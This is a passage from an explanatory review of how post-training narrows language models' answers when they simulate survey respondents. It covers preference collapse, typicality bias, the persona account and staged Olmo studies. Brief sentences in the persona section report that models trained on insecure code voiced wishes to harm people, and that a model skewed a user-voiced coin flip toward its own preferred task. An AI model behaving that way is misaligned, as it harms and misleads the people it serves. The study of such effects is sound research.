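The comparison with repeated ratings is not quite fair, because the prompt for those ratings was about the model's own judgment, while the other prompts were about people's. Dillion and colleagues removed this difference in a second test, which used 36 questions about family and gender roles from an international survey in 32 countries. In the repeated-sampling prompt, they told the model to answer as a randomly selected participant.

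For the answers of all 32 countries combined, GPT-4.1's distance was 0.52 with repeated sampling and 0.13 with direct estimates of the shares. For Llama 3.3 70B, the distances were 0.55 and 0.24, and demographic personas gave 0.37. Most of the improvement therefore remains in this fairer comparison. The survey data appeared after both models' training ended, but the survey was the fifth in a series, so the models may have learned from the results of earlier rounds.

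Predicting which scenarios divide people is harder than estimating a typical distribution. The correlation between estimated and actual standard deviations across the 144 scenarios was 0.53 for GPT-5, 0.35 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.32 for GPT-3.5. GPT-5's estimates accounted for only 28% of the variation in how much people disagreed across scenarios. A model could get a fairly good average distance by giving every scenario a plausible amount of spread, but the correlation measures how well its estimates track the differences between scenarios.

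Accuracy also varied between countries. The average squared error in GPT-4.1's estimates of the mean answer was 0.25 for the United States and 0.84 for Japan. Where no human data exist, a researcher would want the model's reported confidence to show which estimates are poor. GPT-5 reported lower confidence on scenarios where its estimated shares were less accurate, but GPT-3.5 reported higher confidence where its own were less accurate.

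### Answers that belong to the same person

A simulation can match the distribution of people's answers to each question and still misrepresent the population, because people's answers to different questions are related. Suppose 60% of people approve of abortion and 60% approve of assisted dying. If a simulation draws each answer separately from the right distribution, 36% of its respondents will approve of both (0.6 × 0.6), whereas the figure among real people might be 50%.

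| Who answers | Approve of both | Approve of only one | Approve of neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the example | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Separate draws for each question | 36% | 48% | 16% |

Both rows give 60% approval on each question, so checking one question at a time would reveal no difference. A researcher who used the separate draws to estimate how many people hold consistently liberal or conservative views would get a badly wrong answer.

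Survey researchers often summarize how well answers hang together with Cronbach's alpha. For r questions, it is

α = r / (r − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances / variance of the total score)

Each question in the example has a variance of 0.24, so the variances sum to 0.48. Among the people, the total number of approvals has a variance of 0.76, which gives an alpha of 0.74. With separate draws, the variance of the total is 0.48, so alpha is 0.

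In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested whether better answer distributions for single questions lead to better simulated respondents. They used the answers of 263 Lithuanian employees to 68 statements, and built personas from the profiles of 100 of these employees. The statements are about work rather than ethics, but the problem is the same for any questionnaire. They tested 47 ordinary language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and 14 "decision models", a new type that returns a probability for every answer option instead of text.

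The decision models' probabilities, averaged over the personas, came much closer to the human answer shares than their rounded single answers did. But 33 of the 47 ordinary models were better than every decision model at reproducing which answers tended to occur together. An ordinary model wrote all 68 answers in one response, so later answers could depend on earlier ones, whereas a decision model produced a separate distribution for each statement. The two kinds of model also received somewhat different prompts, so the experiment doesn't prove that writing the answers in one response was the reason.

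Newer models were no better than older ones. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė combined five features of each simulated sample, including its answer shares and correlations, into a score from 0 to 1. In five of ten product lines, the newest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than chance would explain, and no newest release scored higher by that much. The best model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.813, while a simple statistical model that had learned the answer shares and correlations from other employees scored 0.824. However, a second sample of 100 real employees scored below the best models, so with samples this small the score can't show how close any model is to real people.

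Persona answers can also hang together too well. Suchecki and Florès estimated how many independent patterns of variation the answers to their 15 questions contained. They used the participation ratio, which is

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where the λs are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between questions. The ratio is 15 if all the questions are unrelated and 1 if a single underlying attitude determines every answer. It was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. Random errors in people's answers weaken the correlations and raise the human figure, so part of the gap may be noise. The direction still fits the earlier result that the models applied a few details of the persona to many questions. A real person might be religious, trusting and in favor of high taxes in a combination that no typical profile would suggest.

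The most demanding test compares simulated answers with those of the actual person behind each persona. In Suchecki and Florès's study, the correlation was only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. The models' answers correlated more strongly with the typical human answer for the same profile (0.59 and 0.55, respectively) than the real people's own answers did (0.44).

Chen and colleagues compared language models with a simple lookup table built from the answers of people who were not in the test. For any combination of demographic details, the table gives the most common answer among people with those details. It correctly predicted 58.9% of individual answers to the US questions. The best language model only matched it, and a standard regression on the same details reached 62.2%. On the international questions, the table was right 38.8% of the time, and the models were right 17% to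 28% of the time. When the same models estimated percentages, their pooled distributions for the US questions were very close to the human ones.

Testing simulated respondents by their accuracy on individuals favors answers that vary too little. If 70% of the people with a certain profile say yes, always answering yes is right 70% of the time. Answering yes in a random 70% of cases has the correct spread but is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Chen and colleagues therefore also used scores that are best when the stated probabilities are correct, and the models still scored worse than the lookup table.

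The table has an advantage over the models because it contains real answers to the test question. The result shows that these models add no information about individuals when such answers exist. It does not show how useful the models are for a question that nobody has yet asked people.

### Fine-tuning on survey data

Developers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on real survey answers. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, report that Cao and colleagues (2025) and Suh and colleagues (2025) trained models to match the share of people in a country or smaller group who chose each answer. Their own experiments show that this kind of training has gaps.

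They fine-tuned Qwen3.5 9B on 28,268 people's answers to some of the European Social Survey's 21 statements about personal values, then tested it on the remaining statements. The table shows the error in the answer shares (0 is a perfect match) and the average error in Cronbach's alpha.

| Training | Error in answer shares | Error in alpha |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.075 | 0.507 |
| One question at a time | 0.024 | 0.363 |
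| Questions in sequence, with earlier answers visible | 0.044 | 0.084 |
| Combined method | 0.024 | 0.078 |

Training on one question at a time made the shares much more accurate, but each simulated person's answers still weren't coherent with one another. Letting the model see each person's earlier answers largely fixed that but made the shares less accurate. To get both accurate shares and coherent answers, Huang and colleagues trained two separate models. The first estimates the share for each answer. The second fills in whole questionnaires one answer at a time, producing 16 candidates for each simulated person. They then weight the completed questionnaires so that the weighted population matches the first model's shares, and draw the simulated population according to those weights.

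For example, suppose the second model approves of both abortion and assisted dying in 40% of its questionnaires, of abortion alone in 10%, of assisted dying alone in 10%, and of neither in 40%. Approval is then 50% on each question, but the first model's estimate is 60% for each. Multiplying a questionnaire's weight by about 1.29 for each approval, then rescaling the weights to add up to 1, raises approval to 60% on both questions. The four shares become about 50%, 10%, 10% and 30%. The individual answers haven't changed, and the two opinions are still closely linked.

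This method had the smallest error in alpha in all 12 comparisons, which covered two surveys, two language models, and combinations of new questions and new countries. It also worked with complete questionnaires from only 1,000 people. The error in alpha was 0.066, but the error in the shares rose to 0.054, more than twice its size with the full data.

The weighting makes the simulated population match the first model's estimates, including any mistakes in them. For the values questionnaire, the error in the shares was 0.014 for familiar questions in new countries and 0.038 when both the questions and the countries were new.

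## How training can turn a majority view into nearly the only answer

When researchers used models to simulate survey respondents, post-trained models gave more repetitive answers than their base models. Post-training could have this effect by making models favor the answer in the example responses, the one most raters preferred, the one most typical of ordinary text, or the one that fits the assistant's character.

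### Imitating a few writers

Imitation training makes a model more likely to give the example response paired with each prompt. If many examples answer the same question, the model that fits them best gives each answer as often as the examples do. Examples from 100 people who split 70/30 would teach a 70/30 split, while examples from two writers who both say yes would teach the model to say yes every time. Imitation doesn't exaggerate the majority in its data, but it can suppress views that the base model had learned and the examples leave out.

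Other language models now often write the example responses, and their answers may already vary little. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of models released with their training data and intermediate versions. One version, Think, learned from about 2.3 million responses by just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Another, Instruct, started from the imitation-trained Think model and learned from about 2.2 million more examples from a wider range of sources, including three OpenAI models.

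Think lost much of its variety during imitation, most of all on questions about values and common misconceptions. Instruct regained some of it. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss to the narrow choice of teachers. But Instruct's examples also left out the step-by-step reasoning that Think's contained, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers.

### From 60% to 98%

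Preference training can exaggerate a majority even when the data records the minority accurately. Raters compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model, which gives each response a score r, to the raters' choices. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, the two scores must differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Reinforcement learning then looks for the answer probabilities π that maximize

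average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ stands for the starting model's probabilities. The KL divergence is the sum of π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over all answers y. It is zero when the trained model matches the starting model and grows as they move apart. The number β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement.

The solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β):

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

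where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses the same solution to train a model on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model, so the result applies to that popular method too.

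With two answers, Z cancels and only the odds matter. If a share p of raters prefer A, then

π*(A)/π*(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

Suppose the starting model is split 50/50 and p is 0.6, so the raters' odds are 1.5 to 1. At β = 1, the trained model keeps those odds and gives answer A 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and it gives answer A about 98% of the time. The table shows how often the trained model would give answer A for other majorities, also starting from a 50/50 split.

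| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. In that range, a 60% majority is enough to make a model's answers nearly unanimous, and at the lower end a 51% majority is enough.

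Sampling at a higher temperature could in principle reverse the effect. Temperature T raises the odds between two one-token answers to the power 1/T, so undoing the tenth power requires a temperature of 10. At a temperature of 2, the model would still output A 88% of the time. Jang and colleagues encountered the same difficulty with GPT-4o.

The numbers depend on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. The example uses the scale on which reward differences equal the log odds of the raters' choices. The formula also gives the result of training that runs to completion, and developers may stop earlier. It therefore predicts the direction of the change better than the exact percentages.

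### Preference collapse

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), Xiao, Li and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the trained model virtually disregards the minority's preference. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure just described. Slocum and colleagues extend the result to more than two answers. In their example, people are asked about the best way to reduce income inequality, and 55% favor a higher minimum wage, while 20%, 15% and 10% favor three other policies. If the model starts by giving all four answers equal probability and β = 0.1, the formula gives the three minority answers a combined probability of about 0.004%, although 45% of people prefer one of them.

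The starting model adds its own bias. Suppose it gives answer A 80% of the time and raters prefer A 60% of the time. Even at β = 1, the odds of A after training are 4 × 1.5 = 6, so the trained model gives A 86% of the time. Xiao and colleagues stress that this happens even if the reward represents the raters' preferences perfectly, and that replacing the KL divergence with other common measures of distance doesn't remove the bias. If raters have no preference between the answers, training doesn't change the starting odds. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that this is true for any β.

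In tests on two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of responses to the same prompt and compared their starting probabilities. One response was often vastly more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Response length may be part of the reason, since a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and usually shrinks as the response gets longer. These figures are for exact wordings, but a model can say yes in countless ways, and its probability of saying yes is the sum over all of them. One response can therefore be far more probable than another even if the model is about equally likely to say yes or no.

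Researchers disagree about which part of the training objective causes the collapse. Slocum and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues blame the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward, which the penalty counteracts. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents the penalty as a protection against collapse, because it keeps the probability of every answer the starting model could give above zero.

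The formula supports the view that the penalty helps, but not enough. Xiao and colleagues show that without the penalty, a model trained on a 51/49 preference would give the majority's answer every time. The penalty gives the minority's answer some probability, but when raters split 80/20 and β is 0.1, that answer appears about once in a million runs. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that collapse is not a failure of training. A collapsed model may have found exactly the solution that the objective specifies, so a better training algorithm would not help unless the objective also changed.

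### What a single reward leaves out

When a reward is fitted to a 60/40 split between two answers, their scores differ by 0.405 whether the raters disagree with one another or each rater wavers between the answers.

If disagreement among raters is mostly noise, favoring the majority can improve the answers, much as a vote among several error-prone judges is more reliable than one judge. Slocum and colleagues mention that raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in a widely used preference dataset, and that researchers think much of this was random error. On a contested moral question, however, favoring the majority removes real differences between people.

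A single reward also discards information about which answers came from the same rater. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a response that approves of abortion and 60% prefer one that approves of assisted dying. As few as 20% of the raters might hold both views. But a model that started evenly split on each question and was trained at β = 0.1 would approve of both about 97% of the time if it answered the two questions independently.

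Some earlier critics, including Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), blamed narrow output on using one reward for people with different preferences. This can't be the whole cause, because Xiao and colleagues showed that training on a reward that captured the split in preferences exactly would still exaggerate the majority. Separate rewards for different groups would help only if training then gave each group's preferred answer a suitable share of the output.

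Raters usually compare whole responses rather than bare verdicts. If the responses that say no are clearer or more polite, raters may choose them for that reason, and training will then make "no" more common. The verdict that comes to dominate may therefore differ from the one most raters hold.

### A preference for familiar text

Raters could narrow a model's answers even when they agree with each other. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that raters tend to prefer familiar, easy-to-read text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They model the reward as a response's true usefulness plus a × ln π₀(y), where π₀(y) is now a base model's probability of the text and a is the strength of the bias.

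To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and helpfulness. Both responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters still tended to find the more typical response more helpful. The estimated weight of typicality was 0.57 when one base model was used to measure it and 0.65 when another was used.

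Substituting this reward into the solution from preference training gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + a/β) × exp(usefulness/β)

If two answers are equally useful, the bias raises the starting model's odds of giving one over the other to the power 1 + a/β. With a = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power is 6.7, and a model that starts out giving one of the answers 60% of the time would end up giving it 94% of the time. This calculation is only illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues estimated the weight a from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole response.

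The estimate may also overstate the bias. Two responses can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organized, and clear writing may also be more typical. Raters who prefer it would then be rewarding its quality rather than its typicality. Training would still favor typical responses, though, so the effect on the model would be similar.

If all answers start out equally likely, majority amplification makes the model converge on the one most raters prefer, whereas typicality bias makes a model converge on whatever the base model already favored, even if raters are indifferent. The one-word census fits typicality bias fairly well, since base models often ranked the assistants' favorite tree or tool first. Moral answers are a harder test of typicality bias because raters are rarely indifferent to them.

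Zhang and colleagues also used their theory to design a prompt. Asking for one joke about coffee produces the most typical joke, so they ask for five jokes with a probability for each. They reason that the most typical reply to that request is a varied list. In creative writing, this prompt made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. It closely resembles direct estimation, and Jang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the two methods on their 100 survey questions.

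### Rules for contested topics

A developer can also narrow the answers on purpose. Suppose a company decides that its assistant shouldn't take sides on abortion, and instructs raters to prefer responses that explain both positions. The raters then judge how well each response follows the rule, and their own opinions hardly matter. If 95% of the comparisons favor the neutral response, training at β = 0.1 makes the model practically certain to give it.

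A rule like this reduces the spread of answers almost to zero if researchers sort them into yes, no and neutral. But it could increase the number of values mentioned in each explanation, because each response may include more considerations than a typical person would mention. Rules can also be applied outside the model's training. Himmelreich, for example, suspected that safety filters had changed GPT-4o's answers to the trolley problem.

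### One character for every role

Preference training changes the probabilities of particular responses. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published on Anthropic's alignment blog, describes training in terms of characters. In this account, a base model learns to simulate many personas in order to predict text by many kinds of people. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users of the finished system mostly talk to that character. Marks and colleagues credit the general idea to earlier writers.

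The account explains why training on one subject could narrow answers on another. In its strictest form, it treats each training example as evidence about which character is speaking. Suppose 60% of a base model's characters would say yes to a moral question and 40% would say no. Half of those who would say yes write in a patient, helpful style, but only a tenth of those who would say no do. Training the model to be patient and helpful would then raise the share of yes from 60% to 88% (0.30 out of 0.34), even if no training example mentioned the question. Marks and colleagues think this strict form goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

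Experiments on other behavior show similar side effects. After researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models also generated statements about wanting to harm people. The effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. This fits the persona account, because writing bad code on request is little evidence of a character's motives.

The simpler alternative that Grief-Albert and colleagues mentioned, a plain loss of entropy, would make every distribution more concentrated around its existing favorite. The two explanations lead to different predictions:

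| | Plain loss of entropy | One assistant character |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | Same as the base model's | Can change to one that suits the Assistant |
| Text outside a chat | As narrow as in a chat | Closer to the base model's |
| Effect of a higher temperature | Brings back the base model's mix of answers | Adds randomness around one character's views |

The evidence on text outside a chat is mixed. When Marks and colleagues removed the usual chat formatting from a request for a poem about cats, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, much as a base model might. That fits the persona account better than a uniform loss of entropy, but it is a single example and doesn't measure how much the model's outputs vary.

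They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message about a coin flip. Heads meant the model would get a harmless question about dice, and tails meant it would get a request for help with poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions that varied the tasks and swapped the sides of the coin, it favored the outcome that led to the task the Assistant preferred. The base model usually gave each side a probability of about half.

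A loss of entropy alone would not consistently favor the Assistant's preferred outcome. But the user was supposed to be speaking, so the result also shows that the Assistant's traits can affect text written in another speaker's voice. Marks and colleagues suggest that these traits may carry over to other characters, which would help explain why simulated respondents resemble one another. They also list other explanations, including that the underlying model has acquired its own preferences.

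Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-trained models exaggerate differences between simulated groups. This is weaker evidence for the persona account than it may seem, because sharpening each group's answers also drives groups apart when their majorities are on opposite sides. Groups with majorities on the same side would be a better test. Sharpening nearly erases the difference between them, whereas an assistant playing stereotypes might keep them apart or even put them on opposite sides.

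People sometimes change their answers to the same moral question, so a single realistic character would too. The persona account can explain why a model's answers vary no more than one person's, but near-certainty on a close question needs another cause, such as the sharpening from preference training. The two explanations are compatible, and Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how completely the persona account explains assistants' behavior.

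### Training that keeps more of the spread

Several training methods change the objective so that its solution is less concentrated. Slocum and colleagues start from the fact that the KL penalty combines two terms, since KL(π ‖ π₀) equals the cross-entropy of π with π₀ minus the entropy of π. The cross-entropy term favors text that the starting model finds probable, and the entropy term favors variety. Normally β controls both. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy a separate weight λ, and the solution for two answers becomes

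π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/λ) × p(y)^(1/λ)

where p(y) is the share of raters who prefer y. Setting λ equal to β gives ordinary preference training. At λ = 1, the raters' shares are no longer raised to a high power, and a small β leaves the starting model little influence.

The ratio λ/β works like a temperature for whole responses. Ordinary temperature acts on each token, so errors accumulate. If each token had a 1% chance of being nonsense, 87% of 200-token responses would contain at least one nonsense token. Scaling the probabilities of whole responses preserves their ranking, so a coherent response stays more likely than a garbled one.

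Slocum and colleagues tested the method on 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. The method offered a better trade-off than ordinary training with a raised temperature in all nine combinations of a quality measure and a diversity measure. It also beat ordinary training by 10% on hard grade-school math problems when the models had 128 attempts. However, quality fell as λ approached 1, and intermediate values, which still favor the majority, gave the best results.

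Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with an entropy term of weight 1. The optimal probabilities are then proportional to exp(r), so they equal the raters' shares. Because this term alone would also give probability to a vast number of meaningless strings, they apply it only to responses that are reasonably probable under the starting model and keep a KL-style penalty for the rest. This reduced the divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

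The improvement did not make Llama-2-7B's text more varied overall. In the same comparison, the paper's entropy measure fell from 1.05 to 0.79, and the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens. Evidently, a model can get better at matching preferences between pairs of responses without writing more varied text.

GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward for good responses that the starting model rarely gives, so that the solution to the training objective makes all good responses equally likely. They report more diversity with no loss of quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the answer's current probability. Without a KL penalty, the solution then gives each answer a probability proportional to its reward, so two answers with rewards of 3 and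 2 would have probabilities of 60% and 40%.

The table shows the formulas' results when raters prefer A 60% of the time and the starting model outputs A 90% of the time.

| Training objective | Share of A in the solution |
|---|---|
| Ordinary preference training, β = 0.1 | 99.8% |
| Ordinary preference training, β = 1 | 93% |
| Soft Preference Learning, β = 0.1, λ = 0.2 | 96% |
| Soft Preference Learning, β = 0.1, λ = 1 | 65% |
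| Preference matching (Xiao and colleagues) | 60% |
| Equal weight for good answers (GX-Chen and colleagues) | 50% |

Equal weight suits tasks with several correct solutions, but on an opinion question it would give a view held by 5% of people the same share as one held by 95%, if both counted as good. Preference matching is the only objective in the table that reproduces the raters' 60/40 split exactly. But the developer recruited those raters, and their split may differ from the wider population's.

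## How much of the narrowing comes from post-training

The formulas for preference training predict that it will exaggerate a majority, but they don't show how much narrowing happens in practice, where developers combine several kinds of training on data about many subjects. To measure the effect, researchers have to compare a model with earlier versions of itself.

An ideal test would use copies of one model from before post-training and after each stage. Researchers would put the same moral questions to every copy many times, and to a large sample of people once. The share of the gap that post-training explains would then be

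(B − P) / (H − P)

where H is the spread of people's answers, B is the base model's spread and P is the finished model's. In the example about lying to a dying relative, the people's variance was 0.21 and the model's was 0.02. If the base model's variance had been 0.12, post-training would account for 0.10 of the 0.19 gap, or 53%.

The formula can give a misleading result if the base model's answers vary for reasons unrelated to people's moral disagreements. A base model that doesn't understand the question and says yes half the time has a variance of 0.25, which would put post-training's share of the narrowing at 121%. The researchers would therefore also have to check that the base model's answers split on the questions that divide people and not on the others.

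Base models and assistants are also hard to question in the same way, because a base model continues text and an assistant is trained for chat. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) examines whether incentives lead models to act against their own moral judgments. The incentive's effect was 0.017 in the base model and 0.015 after imitation training. But the researchers could test the base model only with plain text, which measures chat models inaccurately, so they report its figure as descriptive and not as a valid comparison.

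The available studies each meet some of these conditions, but none meets them all.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues come closest to the ideal on the training side. They studied 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, three stages each of Think and Instruct, and six versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Each version wrote 16 responses per prompt at temperature 0.6, on 15 tasks that included math, code, summaries, stories and value-laden questions.

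The main measure of variety is one minus the average similarity in meaning between pairs of responses, so 0 means all the responses have the same meaning. The table shows how much of the base model's variety each stage removed or restored, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Version | Imitation | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
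| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Preference training may have removed little variety from Think only because imitation had left little to remove. In Instruct, which had more left, preference training removed almost six times as much. Both versions ended with about a third of the original variety, so the choice of training data seems to have affected when variety was lost more than how much.

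The 93% figure also needs care because the rewards were mostly for results a program can check, such as correct math, working code and obeyed instructions, so on many of the tasks they did not push the model towards one answer. Where a reward did apply, reinforcement learning could narrow the responses considerably. On grade-school math problems, for example, the last stage of Instruct's training removed 37% of the base model's variety. The models trained only by reinforcement learning were also much less capable, solving 50–61% of those problems on the first attempt, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think.

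The most relevant task for moral questions is PRISM, a collection of prompts that people wrote to chatbots, many of them about values or controversial subjects. The base model's variety on 500 of these prompts was 0.408. Imitation reduced it to 0.100 in Think and 0.141 in Instruct. The finished models scored 0.091 and 0.090, a loss of 78% from the base model, which was more than on the average task. The effective number of different responses among the 16 responses, a related measure, fell from 4.6 to 1.6. The models trained only by reinforcement learning kept 90–98% of the variety.

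Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, which might have made its answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave the model an empty reasoning block, so that it had to answer at once. The variety of its answers on PRISM barely changed, from 0.091 to 0.102. They conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and that switching off the reasoning doesn't restore variety on any task. Their conclusion holds for the value-laden prompts, but not for summaries of Reddit posts. The variety of Think's summaries doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, although the summaries also got worse.

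All these figures measure how similar the texts are, not whether their moral verdicts agree. Responses that disagree about whether lying to a dying relative is acceptable could count as nearly identical if they discuss the same considerations in similar words, and responses that agree could count as different if they use different examples.

A second measure in the study comes closer to measuring disagreement. A program estimated whether sentences from two responses implied or contradicted each other, on a scale where 0 means they imply each other, 1 means they are unrelated, and anything above 1 means they contradict each other on balance. The PRISM scores were 1.09 for the base model, 1.04 for Think and 0.95 for Instruct, a far smaller fall than 78%. The loss of disagreement on PRISM could therefore be much smaller than the loss of textual variety. But the program matched sentences by their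 position in each response, which is a crude way to compare long responses. Karouzos and colleagues also can't tell whether Think's contradictions reflect different moral stances or incoherence.

### Removed errors and lost variety

Some of a base model's variety consists of mistakes, which training is meant to remove. On six tasks with checkable results, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all the responses and among only the correct ones. For example, if variety fell from 0.20 to 0.05 among all responses and from 0.14 to 0.05 among correct ones, 0.09 of the 0.15 fall, or 60%, would be a real loss of variety, and the rest would come from removing errors.

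Real losses made up an estimated 57–64% of the fall in diversity on math problems and 83% on instructions with checkable requirements, but less than 10% on HumanEval, a coding test. The base model's first attempt at a HumanEval problem was right only 1.6% of the time, so nearly all the variety in its answers came from different wrong answers.

Nobody can repeat this calculation for moral questions without deciding which answers are correct. A rough substitute is to check whether the base model's varied responses were good. When GPT-4.1-mini compared responses to the PRISM prompts, it preferred Think's responses over the base model's 94% of the time and Instruct's over the base model's 91% of the time. A language model may favor conventional answers, so these percentages aren't a neutral measure of quality. But they suggest that the base model's variety included a lot of rambling or irrelevant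 text, and that the 78% loss overstates the loss of variety among sensible answers.

### Distance from a requested split

Jang and colleagues avoided the problem of judging text by asking models to give answers in a specified split. They compared open base models with their post-trained versions on five targets: a fair coin, a 70/30 split, an even split among five options, and two uneven five-way splits. Each model answered 200 times per target. The table shows the average total variation distance between the models' answers and the targets.

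| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.24 | 0.44 |

According to its public description, Mistral's post-training used imitation but not reinforcement learning from human feedback, so a model can get worse at this task without that stage. The researchers also tested OLMo-2 after each stage. The distance rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after imitation, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Imitation and preference training added similar amounts, whereas in Olmo 3's Think version imitation accounted for nearly all of the increase. Jang and colleagues warn that each stage builds on the previous one, so the increases don't show what each kind of training would do alone.

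Qwen2.5-Coder helps test whether any further training would disturb a base model, whatever the training's content. Its developers started from the same base model and trained it on trillions more tokens of code and other text that didn't teach it to follow instructions. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the instruction-trained version's was 0.540.

The difference in prompts is harder to rule out. The base models saw three worked examples in plain text, while the post-trained models answered in a chat. Jang and colleagues removed this difference by changing only the weights. They subtracted the base model's weights from the post-trained model's to get the update that training had made, then added a fraction α of it back to the base model:

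θ(α) = θ_base + α(θ_tuned − θ_base)

The model is the base model at α = 0 and the post-trained model at α = 1. At α = 1.25, the update is a quarter larger than the one post-training actually made. Every version received the same plain-text prompt.

| Distance from the targets | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, imitation stage | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
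| Qwen2.5, all post-training | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

This is the best evidence that post-training itself causes the change, since the distance generally rises with the size of the update while the prompt stays the same. Qwen2.5's distance in its normal chat format was 0.540, so about three quarters of its increase appeared without the chat format. That is some evidence against the idea that narrowing belongs to an assistant character, because plain text should then have brought back more of the base model's behavior. But the blended weights don't correspond to any real stage of training, so the intermediate values don't show how the change develops over time.

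The distance can grow for reasons other than a loss of variety. Across the five targets, the most common answer has an average share of 46%. In Qwen2.5, the average probability of the model's most likely answer rose from 59% at α = 0 to 85% at α = 1, which is clearly too concentrated. In OLMo-2 it rose only from 40% to 48%, close to the targets' average. Much of OLMo-2's extra distance after imitation may therefore come from putting too much probability on the wrong options, or from answers that are too concentrated on some targets and too spread out on others.

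The targets also had no moral content. A model that can't follow an instruction to say yes 70% of the time might still split its answers 70/30 on a moral question without being told to.

### Preference training in earlier models

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024), an older study, isolates the effect of preference training and compares the results with people. It tested five pairs of models with 7 billion parameters. In one task, each simulated person named the color they most associated with each of 199 words, and did this twice. The researchers compared the variation within each person's answers with the variation between people. People scored 15.82 on the resulting measure of individual differences, and no model came close.

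In the other task, people and language models judged, for example, whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. A statistical model used the answers to estimate the probability that a population holds more than one concept of each word. Among people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most language models scored lower, and preference training reduced the probability by a further 0.079 on average. Preference training also reduced scores on the color task, though the models based on Google's Gemma were a partial exception in both tasks.

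The study can't measure the whole effect of post-training, because four of the five models tested before preference training had already learned to follow instructions. The fifth, Llama 2, was a base model, but Murthy and colleagues left it out of both sets of results because it gave so many invalid answers. Since the models' answers were mostly less diverse than people's even before preference training, a large part of the gap must come from imitation training, the base model, or the way the researchers simulated individuals.

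### Questions that people agree on

Post-training can also bring a model's answers closer to people's. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets of human answers, including moral dilemmas, opinion surveys and economic choices. They scored how well a model predicted the share of people who chose each option. The score is roughly

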